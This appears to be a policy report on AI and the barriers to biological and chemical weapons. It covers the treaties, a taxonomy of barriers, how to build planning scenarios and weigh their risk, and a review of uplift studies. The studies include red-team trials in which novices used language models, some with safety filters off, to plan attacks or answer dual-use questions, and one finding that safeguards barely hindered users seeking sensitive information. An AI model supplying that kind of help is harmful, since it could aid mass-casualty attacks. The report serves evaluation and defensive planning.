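# AI and the barriers to biological and chemical weapons: planning scenarios for national security

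## The weapons, the AI tools and what counts as a barrier

A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism or a toxin used deliberately to harm people, animals or plants. A chemical weapon is a toxic chemical used deliberately to kill or injure. International law bans both, and in the past almost only states, with trained staff and large budgets, have built them in any quantity. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, security planners have had to ask whether an AI model could help novices, meaning people with little or no laboratory training, make such weapons. To answer that, they need to distinguish between the different tools called "AI" and between the different barriers that stop a novice from making a weapon.

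### Two treaties and one inspectorate

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. It was the first multilateral treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists 189 member states on its treaty page, *Biological Weapons Convention*. Each state agrees never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, to destroy any it holds or convert them to peaceful use, and not to help anyone else get them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only their use. Each state must also outlaw the same activities on its own territory, which extends the ban to private individuals.

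*Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025), a set of briefings for the European Union, notes that the member states read the ban as covering every microbe and toxin, natural or artificial. The ban therefore also covers weapons built around organisms designed with AI.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, acquisition, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons. Under Article II, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and keeps only types and amounts that fit that purpose. *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), explains that a chemical doesn't have to be on an official list to be covered by the ban. Toxins, which are poisons made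 by living things, fall under both this treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention.

Only the chemical treaty has an inspecting body, the OPCW, which it created to carry out its terms. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* describes how the system works: governments declare what they hold, inspectors visit weapons facilities and industrial sites, and any member that doubts another's compliance can demand a surprise inspection, which the other has no right to refuse. The biological treaty does not contain the word "verification". Negotiators tried and failed to add a system of checks in the 1990s. Reinhold and colleagues explain that checks are difficult in any case because biological agents exist in nature and reproduce, and the relevant equipment and know-how are found in many ordinary branches of science.

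Diplomats in Geneva are still trying to fix this. At the end of August, the observer Richard Guthrie reported in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) that a working group had agreed on most of its draft report and had five working days left, in December, to settle the rest. Even if the group succeeds, there will be no inspectors soon, because the passages on verification still under negotiation concern what future discussions of it might cover.

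The gap between the two treaties matters less when the concern is novices, though. OPCW inspectors deal with governments and the sites they declare, not with individuals working in private. Finding those individuals is the job of police, customs officers and suppliers, who work under national laws that both treaties require. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, also requires every UN member to keep these weapons from non-state groups.

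### Three kinds of AI tool

A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a general-purpose AI model that answers questions and carries out tasks in text. Its developers train it on vast amounts of writing, and anyone who can type can use it, often for free. The Federation of American Scientists, a US think tank, says in *Converging Risks* (2026) that the leading systems in May 2026 could search and summarise large bodies of text, write and correct software, analyse scientific material, and help a user plan scientific work with many steps, but that their performance was uneven. A model can also give a fluent but false answer, and novices are the least able to notice the error.

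Biological design tools are specialised AI models that learn from biological data to predict or design molecules and organisms. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Chemists have similar tools for designing drugs. A biological design tool produces a structure or a sequence rather than the explanation a language model would give. Someone still has to know what to ask for, judge whether the result makes sense and test it in a laboratory, because the output is only a prediction.

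*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study sponsored by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, describes agents as systems in which a language model works in repeated steps, uses the internet and other software, and takes actions on a person's behalf. The user sets a goal, and the model chooses a first step, carries it out with software, reads the result and picks the next step. It can continue like this for a long time without anyone intervening. Unlike a chatbot, which only gives its user a plan, an agent also carries out the parts that a computer can do.

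These categories overlap, since the software that an agent uses may include a design tool. For this reason, participants at a roundtable held by the Federation of American Scientists in June 2025, and described in its *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), argued that evaluators should look at whole systems as people really use them. A language model that looks harmless alone and a design tool that only specialists can operate may pose a greater risk in combination. Evaluators would have to test the two together to find out how much greater, because they can't infer it from the separate parts.

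### More people, or worse harm

AI might enable more people to do harm, or it might increase the worst harm that experts could do. Much of the disagreement in this field comes from failing to distinguish these two effects.

One way to distinguish widening access from raising the maximum harm is to count the people able to cause each level of harm, from an incident with a few injuries to a catastrophe. A tool widens access when it enables more people to cause a level of harm that somebody could already cause, and it raises the maximum when it enables someone to cause more harm than anyone could before. Bajema and Zarka call the first effect "uplift" and the second "raising the ceiling", though other writers use "uplift" more broadly, for how much better anyone does with an AI model than with the resources they already had.

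The roundtable participants tended to connect language models with the first effect and biological design tools with the second. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it has limits. Experts use chatbots too, and the specialists whom Bajema and Zarka interviewed thought that states with skilled staff and their own data stood to gain the most from all kinds of AI. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, treats lower barriers for inexperienced people as the most immediate danger and AI-assisted design as the gravest in the long run.

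The common claim that AI "helps novices" leaves out how far up the scale the help takes them. A tool that brings a thousand more people to the bottom of the scale widens access, and so does one that brings ten more people near the top, but a government would prepare for these in very different ways. In the first case, it would expect more attempts, most of them small or botched, and would rely on police work and local emergency services. In the second, it would prepare for a rare event on a national scale. A higher maximum is a different problem again, because the actors may be states, which can build their own models and so are not constrained by a public chatbot's refusals.

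### What a barrier is

A barrier is a condition that an actor does not yet meet but must meet before it can attack with a biological or chemical weapon. Barriers therefore differ between actors. A novice lacks written knowledge that a professional microbiologist mostly has already, so a tool that supplies it helps the novice much more. An actor that overcomes all but one of its barriers still cannot attack.

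Six classes cover most of what the literature discusses.

| Barrier | What the actor needs | What a model that produces text could change |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | A settled wish to do this kind of harm by this means | Little, and only indirectly |
| Written knowledge | Facts and explanations that someone has set down | The most, since finding and explaining text is what it does |
| Practical skill | Hands and judgement that come from practice | Some, through advice; experts dispute how much |
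| Materials | The physical substances | It can supply none |
| Facilities | Suitable space, equipment and safety measures | It can supply none |
| Risk of being caught | To finish before anyone notices and intervenes | Uncertain |

Intent gets the least attention, and Bajema and Zarka think this distorts the debate. They point out that information relevant to biological harm has become easier to find over the past three decades, yet few non-state groups have gone from interest to action. This is partly because violent groups usually have access to conventional weapons that are easier to get and control. Bajema and Zarka's interviewees widely believed that AI does not change most actors' desire to use biological weapons, but planners worry about the exceptions. Intent also depends partly on the other barriers, since someone who had dropped an idea as hopeless might return to it if an AI tool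 made it look feasible, whether or not it was.

The argument that written knowledge is the smaller part of the problem rests mainly on history. Reinhold and colleagues argue that more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded with biological weapons if obtaining a pathogen and reading the scientific literature were enough. They think handling is the greater difficulty, because living organisms change and respond to their surroundings, so people learn to work with them through long trial and error. Specialists call this tacit knowledge, meaning skill that comes from practice and is hard to put into words. They add that a pathogen is not yet a weapon, because the scale of any harm also depends on how and where someone releases it. This is good evidence about the past, but weaker evidence about a time when AI tools can answer questions about the literature.

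Materials and facilities are physical things that text cannot produce. Governments and firms create some of the obstacles to obtaining them. The Australia Group, an informal group of 42 states and the European Union, keeps common lists of chemicals, organisms and equipment whose export its members control, and many makers of synthetic DNA check what customers order and who they are. A language model could affect these barriers only through the others, by changing what a person knows or how well they plan.

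The risk of being caught makes every other barrier harder to overcome. Someone who has to hide cannot freely ask colleagues for help, hire staff or start again after a visible accident. Bajema and Zarka list secrecy, scarce resources and time pressure among the reasons why making a process work is much harder than knowing how it should work.

### The violin and the manual

Removing one barrier does not necessarily make a whole task feasible. Suppose that 1,000 people each try to build a violin fit for a concert soloist. Half of them find and understand the instructions. Of those 500, one in a hundred also has the patience, manual skill, seasoned wood and workshop that the job requires, so five people succeed. If all 1,000 had a perfect manual, and the other 500 succeeded at the same rate as the first group, ten people would succeed and 990 would still fail.

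The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any barrier. If a fraction *p* of people would have cleared a barrier anyway, removing it multiplies the number who succeed by 1/*p*, provided that the people it lets through do as well at the remaining barriers as those who would have cleared it anyway. If *p* is one half, the number who succeed doubles. If only one person in fifty had understood the instructions, the same manual would have multiplied that number by fifty, though from a much smaller start. So two people can agree that a model explains science superbly and still disagree about the danger, because they disagree about how many people were being stopped by the lack of an explanation.

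The violin comparison fails in two ways, and both should concern planners. First, one extra weapon, unlike five extra violins, might be a disaster, so a small absolute increase can matter even when nearly everyone still fails. Second, when the glue does not hold, a user can ask a language model what went wrong, which is impossible with a manual. The Belfer Center report argues that models can help users troubleshoot and can stand in for some knowledge that once took decades of experience to acquire. It also says that the physical bottlenecks still matter but are weakening. Bajema and Zarka accept that AI can suggest fixes but deny that it can replace dexterity or an experienced technician's judgement, at least until it works closely with capable robots.

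Their conclusion comes from a survey, interviews and a workshop, and they did not test what people could do with a model's help. It also dates from September 2025, which is old for this technology. The Federation of American Scientists roundtable concluded, more cautiously, that policymakers should not assume that impressive answers turn into real-world ability, or that today's bottlenecks will last.

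## What a planning scenario is, and when it is plausible enough to use

A government has to decide what to pay for this year without knowing how long today's bottlenecks will last. It can test its decisions and look for gaps with a planning scenario, which is an invented but reasoned course of events. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), in its *Risk Lexicon* (2010), defines a scenario as a hypothetical situation made up of a hazard, whoever or whatever the hazard affects, and the surrounding conditions. If the events actually happen, DHS calls them an incident.

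### Forecasts, threat levels and worst cases

A planning scenario describes something that might happen so that people can prepare for it. It differs from a forecast, which is a claim about what will happen, usually with a probability attached, and which events can prove wrong. An office manager can hold a fire drill without expecting a fire that day, and the drill is useful if people learn something about the exits. Rich Girven, whose team at the research institute RAND runs exercises about AI crises, describes their goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

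A threat assessment judges which real people and groups want to attack and which could. For example, *UK National Threat Level raised to SEVERE* (Cabinet Office, 2026) reports that on 30 April the UK's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre raised the national threat level from "substantial" to "severe" because it now thought an attack highly likely. A police commander can use that judgement to decide how many officers to put on the street, but it does not show a hospital manager whether the wards could cope with an attack.

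In a red-team test, people play the attacker against a real system, for instance by trying to get a language model to give help that its developer has forbidden. The result shows how that system behaved on that day. Planners can use it to choose a realistic assumption about what a model would do, but they still have to work out what would happen next.

Worst cases are the hardest to distinguish from planning scenarios, because so many scenarios describe a kind of worst case. A pure worst case has no natural limit, since a writer can always double the death toll. British planners therefore use a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk once planners have excluded highly unlikely extremes. According to an official description of the method, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry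 (2024), a common standard keeps officials from comparing the best case for some risks with the worst case for others.

### Building one from the decision outwards

The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a study by the body that advises the US government on science, recommends starting with the decision that the analysis is meant to inform. *Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA) Stakeholder Preparedness Review (SPR)*, a training page from FEMA, the federal emergency agency, teaches local planners in the United States to list threats first, then give them context, and then set targets for what the community should be able to do. The two approaches overlap because local planners also need to know what they are testing before they can finish their list. According to the State of Oklahoma's *Threat and Hazard Identification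 and Risk Assessment (THIRA)*, a threat belongs on the list only if it would strain at least one of the community's core capabilities more than any other threat would.

Suppose a regional health authority has to decide whether to staff its public laboratory at weekends, which would cost £3 million a year. The rest of the scenario is there to test that decision.

The next part of a scenario is the actor. A lone person has the least money and help, but also the fewest confidants who might go to the police. A group can pool skills and savings, but each new member may talk or quarrel. A state may have laboratories, trained staff and years to prepare, and it usually wants something specific, such as an advantage in war or a killing that it can deny. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026) groups deliberate misuse with accidents and natural outbreaks, which is sensible for a health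 authority because it may not know at first which one it is facing.

The actor's aims and resources come next, because they determine what the actor would count as success and what would make it give up. Because attackers have aims and resources, they can respond to new defences in ways a flood cannot. They may wait, choose another target, bring in more resources or change their plans, which DHS calls threat shifting. This is one reason scenarios about attackers go out of date quickly. The UK government assesses the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over the next five years, but assesses malicious acts over only two. For the laboratory case, the planners choose a group of four people with modest savings and one science degree between them, who want to frighten the region's government.

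Then the planners have to say what AI adds. They can use a question from Stewart (2024), *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production*, which asked evaluators whether a model has "a distinct and new role" or repackages what is already online. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The clearest way to answer is to write the scenario twice, with the model and without it. Suppose the planners guess that the group would have a 1% chance of getting as far as an attack on its own, and a 3% chance with a model's help. They can then check whether the difference changes the decision. It probably doesn't change this one, since the case for weekend staff depends mostly on how often outbreaks of any kind first come to light on a Saturday. The planners can therefore leave AI out of the scenario. If they were deciding whether to restrict access to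 a model, the argument would depend almost entirely on the difference between 1% and 3%.

A scenario should describe the consequences in enough detail to show who would be strained. In the invented case, 240 people fall ill over nine days and go to six hospitals, so no hospital has enough cases to cause alarm. The planners might add frightened people who are not ill but want a test, since the laboratory would have to process their samples too.

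Warning signs are dated events that someone could have noticed. For example, a supplier reports a customer who could not explain an order, a relative calls the police, or two family doctors see the same odd symptoms in the same week. Each of these is far more often innocent than sinister. The National Academies ask analysts to allow for false alarms as well as missed signals, and players will learn to trust clues too much if every clue in a scenario turns out to be real.

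The last part of a scenario is its decision points. Suppose a duty doctor has four similar cases at six on Friday evening. She must decide whether to call in the laboratory staff, who are not on duty until Monday, and whether to tell the police, and she may not know whom to ring. For each decision point, the planners write down who decides, what that person knows by then, and how long the choice can wait. If they leave this part out, people may not act on the scenario, however frightening its figures. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* found that all four governments of the UK knew their reasonable worst case, in which up to 80% of the population would catch the virus, and still failed to take the necessary steps. The chair called February 2020 "a lost month".

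Detail helps a scenario only up to a point. The National Academies point out that each added detail makes the exact scenario less likely, because it is one more thing that has to be true. If a scenario depends on five independent assumptions, each with an even chance of being right, the chance that all five hold is about 3%. Yet vivid detail makes a scenario feel more convincing. A scenario should therefore include only the details that could change the decision.

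### Why the method can stay in a black box

Planners can usually leave out how the attack works. They specify only its effects, such as how many people fall ill, how quickly, and whether they infect others.

This works because much of the response is the same whatever the cause. The UK government prepares for the "common consequences" that many risks share, and keeps stockpiles and expert teams that it could use in any emergency. The duty doctor needs a laboratory, a phone number and spare beds, and nobody at the exercise needs to know what the attackers did in private. Because the box is empty, dozens of people can also discuss a scenario, and a government can publish it, without giving anyone a plan for an attack. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a fuller internal assessment and, according to its guide, omits some highly sensitive areas.

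Some decisions do depend on the technical details of the weapon. A government needs specialists who know those details to choose which medicines to stockpile or to tell suppliers which orders to check more closely. Those specialists can work confidentially and pass on only their conclusions, for example that a treatment exists but has to reach patients within two days.

Working from consequences has two weaknesses, and Britain met both in the pandemic. First, planners may fill in the outputs only once. NHS Providers' *UK Covid-19 Public Inquiry Module 1 report* (2024), a summary for hospital managers, lists among the Inquiry's findings that the country had relied too much on a single scenario, pandemic influenza. The Inquiry recommended that officials assess a wider range of scenarios. For a black box, this means rerunning the exercise with different outputs, such as a disease that spreads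 before symptoms appear and then one that doesn't spread at all. Second, people who start from the consequences can come to accept them. According to NHS Providers, the Inquiry also found that planning had focused on coping with the disease's impact rather than on preventing its spread. A scenario that opens with 240 patients will not test whether anyone could have stopped the group, so planners who care about prevention have to begin the scenario earlier, at the warning signs.

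### Possible, plausible and probable

An event is possible if nothing known rules it out, and probable if there is good reason to expect it. A plausible event falls between the two, and plausibility is the hardest of the three to define. A workable test is whether planners can describe a chain of causes leading to the event and give evidence for each link. The British method, described in a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, is close to this test. It requires a scenario to be "challenging yet plausible" and to rest on suitable background information, such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent.

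Whether a scenario is plausible therefore depends on the reasons for thinking it could happen, and a plausible scenario can still be very improbable. For example, a win for a particular ticket in next week's lottery is very improbable but entirely plausible, since everyone knows how it would happen. For the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), officials first draft a scenario, discarding extreme or implausible variations, and then score how likely it is to occur within five years. A scenario can pass the first stage and still get the lowest possible score for likelihood.

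A small group with some training, which would have attempted an attack anyway, could get further because an AI model answers its questions. This scenario is plausible enough to plan around, although the evidence that models help is better for written knowledge than for practical skill. The claim that anybody with a chatbot can now cause mass casualties is less plausible. It may not be strictly impossible, but it requires every barrier to fail at once, and there is no evidence for several of the steps involved. Neither scenario is probable enough that a planner should expect it this year.

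A judgment of plausibility needs a date because the evidence for the links changes. A scenario that planners rightly rejected in 2023, when AI models were much weaker, is worth reassessing now.

### A ranking that rests on a guess

Once a scenario counts as plausible, planners need to know how much attention it deserves relative to other risks. They usually multiply the event's yearly probability by the harm it would do. The result is the expected loss, the average yearly harm over very many years.

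In a hypothetical comparison, event A has a 10% chance of happening each year and would kill 100 people, so its expected loss is 10 deaths a year. Event B has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year and would kill 10 million, so its expected loss is 100 deaths a year. On these figures, B deserves ten times as much attention as A, even though it almost certainly won't happen in the lifetime of anyone alive today. But if the estimate for B is wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, its expected loss could be as low as 1 death a year or as high as 10,000.

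| Event | Chance in any year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10 | 100 | 10 |
| B, if the estimate is 100 times too high | 1 in 10 million | 10 million | 1 |
| B, as estimated | 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 100 |
| B, if the estimate is 100 times too low | 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | 10,000 |

B is now either a tenth as important as A or a thousand times as important, and we cannot tell which from experience. Suppose we had good records for 80 years and B never happened. The chance of that would be 92% if B's true probability were 1 in 1,000 a year, and over 99.99% if it were 1 in 10 million. Because the record would be likely in both cases, it barely helps us choose between them. DHS accepts that past frequencies generally cannot be used to give a precise probability for a catastrophic terrorist attack. Experts can still offer a degree of belief,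 but it remains a judgement even when they write it as a number.

Official scales don't solve this problem. The lowest likelihood band in the UK government's risk register covers anything under 0.2%, assessed over two years for malicious acts. All three versions of B fall in that band, though the highest is only just below the limit. So two threats whose expected losses differ by a factor of 10,000 would get the same score.

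Averaging the guesses makes matters worse. A planner who gives equal weight to the three versions of B gets an expected loss of about 3,400 deaths a year. Nearly all of that comes from the highest estimate, so whoever supplies that estimate largely determines the result. But a planner who leaves B out because nobody can measure it is treating its expected loss as zero.

DHS describes a more modest calculation, break-even analysis, in which the analyst works out how likely an attack would have to be for a measure to be worth its cost. Decision makers then judge whether the real threat is above that level. B matches A when its yearly chance is 1 in a million. Whether B is more likely than that is still a hard question, but people can give reasons for their answers without needing an exact figure. If every serious estimate falls on the same side of that threshold, the differences between them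 don't affect the decision.

### Do AI scenarios crowd out weapons already in use?

Two specialists in these weapons, April Arnold and Al Mauroni, think the whole exercise has gone wrong. Arnold has worked on arms control agreements for 15 years, and Mauroni has worked on US military defence against chemical and biological weapons for 40. *Possible Is Not Plausible* (Arnold and Mauroni, August 2026) argues roughly as follows.

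1. States are using and developing these weapons now. Russia is using a chemical weapon in Ukraine, and the Chinese military is rethinking biological warfare.
2. The money and expertise for dealing with them are scarce. The Pentagon's budget for chemical and biological defence has stayed largely flat for 20 years, and the government has closed or shrunk several specialist offices.
3. Incidents are few and secrecy is heavy, so almost any scenario can be made to look plausible, and the loudest voices prevail over the best informed.
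4. Scenarios of AI-enabled biological attack rest on proofs of concept, and many of the people promoting them come from other fields.
5. When officials spread the same money over more potential weapons, the defences that troops and emergency services actually have get worse.

Arnold and Mauroni conclude that the hypothetical threat should not replace existing ones until analysts have a threat assessment, or a framework for decisions, that goes beyond proof of concept. This is narrower than the headline suggests. They grant that the worries about AI "may be valid", but they object to letting a scenario alone decide strategy and want officials to stress-test its assumptions against real incidents first.

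Much of this is hard to dispute. The third premise describes the same weakness as the example of events A and B, where the most frightening guess dominates the average. The fifth is simple arithmetic if the budget is fixed. But the argument lacks evidence that AI scenarios have displaced anything. Arnold and Mauroni themselves report that the defence budget stayed flat through the alarm over Iraq in 2002 and through Syria's chemical attacks, which suggests that neither headlines nor real attacks change it much. Money could still shift within a flat total, and they give the example of officials using the loose word "biothreat" to spend defence funds on natural outbreaks. But AI scenarios did not cause that shift towards natural disease. Arnold and Mauroni show that attention has moved in the press and in policy debate, but it is still an inference that this has made defences worse.

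Waiting for a threat assessment could also leave too little time to build anything. Such an assessment looks for actors with intent and capability, and the fear about AI is that people who had no capability last year might acquire some. The assessment might not find those people until they show themselves, and other kinds of evidence could arrive sooner. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) drew a research agenda from five expert workshops. The agenda includes better methods of risk assessment, so work on the framework that Arnold and Mauroni ask for has at least been proposed.

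Scenarios are useful because the worst events leave planners little or no record to work from. The National Academies make this point about nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, where direct experience is sparse, and cite earlier advice to use scenarios when little or nothing is known about an event's likelihood or impact. Britain has the same problem with biological and chemical weapons. The Cabinet Office's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks*, from the 2023 edition of the risk register, records two small attacks, in 2006 and 2018, but no large deliberate one. A planner who relied on that record alone would prepare only for poisonings of particular people. The pandemic also showed the danger of relying on precedent, because British planners had based their preparations on influenza.

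The reply defeats the objection "this has never happened before," but it gives no positive reason to believe a scenario, because the lack of a record supports every scenario that has never happened equally well. Positive reasons have to come from evidence about the separate steps in a scenario, and more of that evidence exists than the reply implies. The National Academies describe how analysts can build the probability of a whole scenario from the conditional probabilities of its steps. Researchers can measure whether novices do better at a laboratory task with a model's help, and experiments have now tested some of the steps for AI. Historians can also study why past groups gave up.

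The two sides are mostly answering different questions. The reply is right about which scenarios planners may consider, and Arnold and Mauroni are right about which ones should affect spending. It seems reasonable to require stronger evidence for more expensive responses. An afternoon's exercise costs little, so a plausible story is enough to justify it. A new programme that takes staff away from protecting soldiers against chemicals already in use should need much more, including evidence for each link in the scenario and a break-even figure that holds up when the guesses behind it change.

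Measures that help in many scenarios, such as keeping a laboratory open at weekends, would be worth having even if the AI threat came to nothing, so they seem to avoid the choice. Arnold and Mauroni would probably still object, because they call spending defence money on general health protection "mission creep". Longer laboratory hours do not supply soldiers with working gas masks.

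## Uplift: what it means and what the experiments found

The planners in the weekend-laboratory example guessed that a small group working without a model would have a 1% chance of getting as far as an attack, and that a model's help would raise the chance to 3%. The difference is the model's uplift. In the past three years researchers have tried to replace such guesses with measurements. They usually give some people a model, give similar people only the internet, and compare how many in each group succeed.

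### Two success rates and a baseline

The simplest measure of uplift is the risk ratio, a term from medicine, where researchers more often count illnesses than successes:

risk ratio = success rate with AI ÷ success rate without AI

A ratio of 1 means the model makes no difference, a higher ratio means it helps, and a lower one means it hinders. The planners' guess, a rise from 1% to 3%, gives a ratio of 3. A rise from 30% to 90% gives the same ratio but would be a far bigger change in practice, so a planner needs the difference between the two rates (2 percentage points in the first case, 60 in the second) as well as the ratio.

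Measured uplift depends on the baseline as much as on the model. Researchers will usually find less uplift if the comparison group can use textbooks, videos and forums than if it has nothing. The baseline is also getting harder to define, because search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results, and the larger studies had to block or avoid these to keep the comparison group free of AI. "Internet only" therefore describes the internet of 2022 better than today's. That baseline is right for measuring what AI as a whole has changed, but a company deciding whether to release another model needs to know what it would add to the models people can already get.

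A benchmark score measures how well a model does a set of tasks by itself. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 routine laboratory tasks in which a model has to interpret raw experimental data. A model's score on them can't show uplift, because the test has no human users and no baseline group. A model could get nearly everything right and still give no uplift, either because its users ask the wrong questions or because they would have found the answers anyway.

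A third quantity is how readily a model answers. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a benchmark that Scale AI built with a US government standards centre. It tests whether models recognise harmful intent in chemistry questions where the same answer could serve research or harm. A model that refuses a request gives no help with it, whatever its knowledge. But a model that answers may be wrong, and a developer can change what a model refuses without changing its knowledge. Studies of uplift therefore have to state whether participants used a model with its safeguards on or off, since testing with them on measures the product as sold, while testing with them off is closer to measuring what the model could do.

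### Plans on paper

Much of the early work asked people to write an attack plan, which experts then graded. Nobody carries out the plans, so this is cheaper and safer than a laboratory trial. The best-known example is the red-team study that RAND published in 2024. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The experts' ratings of the plans' viability did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least that large about 64% of the time.

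The RAND study tested the models of summer 2023, so it doesn't show whether current chatbots help, though people still cite it as evidence that they don't. Its 15 teams were also too few to rule out a moderate effect from the models it tested.

Gupta and colleagues, who worked at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran a much larger version on a model that Amazon had not yet released. They recruited 527 non-experts, of whom 276 worked on biological or chemical scenarios. These participants had each taken at least one relevant university course, or its equivalent, but had not finished a degree in the subject. Some planned with only a search engine and some with the model. Others planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

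The team decided in advance that uplift would count as "material" only if the gain was statistically significant, was worth at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. Neither the biological nor the chemical plans met that test, even though the experts rated the model's instruction as good as a specialist's, or better, in 19% to 69% of the assisted plans, depending on the field.

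How reassuring these results are depends on the threshold for uplift. A gain worth 8% of the scale would not have met it, and neither would a gain that appeared only in revised plans. Something like the second case happened with the non-scientific parts of the chemical plans, which came close to the threshold. But the test did find uplift in one of the two other fields the study covered, and Amazon retrained the model and tightened its filters before a wider release. Because the test could detect uplift, its negative results are more informative than RAND's, but they are results about plans, and the experts could only estimate whether any plan would have worked.

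The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer, much smaller trial. The AI company Reflection issued the report in November for Beam, its first open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. Twenty people without scientific or technical education had five hours to write a plan for a hypothetical laboratory project involving a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model already available. No comparison group had only the internet.

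Nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, as did eight of the ten Kimi users, so the median was zero in both groups. The averages were 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi, but one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the Kimi average falls to about 1.1.

Reflection concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial cannot support this, because uplift is measured against people who have no model, and everyone in the trial had one. The trial could test whether Beam helps more than a model already in circulation, which is a reasonable question for a company about to release a model. The results lean towards no, though Reflection grants that 20 people are too few for statistical significance.

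The two medians of zero are also less reassuring than they look, because planners concerned about novices worry mostly about the exceptional one. In this trial, one person in twenty got much further than the rest. Without a baseline, we can't tell whether that was due to the model or the person.

### Answers on a screen

The strongest evidence of uplift comes from tasks that people can finish at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy and answered many written questions over two months, sometimes with models and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did one long task,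 either with models or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

The main result is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with models did better on seven of the eight question sets. The team had scores from experts without AI for four of the sets, and the novices with models beat the experts on three of those, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

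Zhang and colleagues label the interval around the 4.16 figure an odds ratio, which differs from a risk ratio. Odds are successes divided by failures. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without models, or odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 and converting back to a percentage gives about 18%, which fits the adjusted figure of "over 17%" for people with models. The risk ratio is therefore about 3.5, and converting the ends of the interval the same way gives roughly 2.4 to 5.3. A September review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the figure as "4.16 times more accurate", and planners will probably see it in that form.

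The corrected effect is still large, and even the low end of its range is more than a doubling. But novices with models still got about five in six answers wrong. Ten people supplied most of the written answers, so the result depends heavily on a few individuals. Participants also knew which condition they were in, and a few found some of the questions online.

The study also touched on the models' willingness to help, since participants used models with safeguards. According to its summary, 89.6% of participants with models "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information. More precisely, they gave no indication of difficulty in what they wrote. This is weaker evidence than reporting that it was easy, but it hardly suggests that the safeguards hindered them much.

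The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar result. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that non-experts who used leading models to write a virology protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people using the internet alone (interval 2.8 to 7.9). This too is an odds ratio, so its practical meaning depends on how often people succeed without a model.

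| Success without a model | Success with a model, at 4.7 times the odds | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 4.4 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

The odds ratio is nearly the same as the risk ratio when success is rare, but it makes the effect seem much bigger than it is when success is common. Anyone using "4.7 times" in a scenario should first find out which row applies.

Most of AISI's other published results in biology and chemistry are benchmark scores. Models first beat biologists with doctorates on its open-ended questions in early 2024, and by late 2025 they exceeded its expert baseline by up to 60%. On questions about troubleshooting experiments, the best models scored almost 90% higher than experts. These scores show that models can give useful advice to someone who is able to use it.

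### Eight weeks at the bench

Plans and quiz answers don't test hands-on laboratory work. Earlier hands-on studies were small or short. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes one of them, a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The pilot took employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and compared those who had an AI model with those who had only the internet.

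The research group Active Site ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks, 153 people worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. None had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, though half were from biological fields. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

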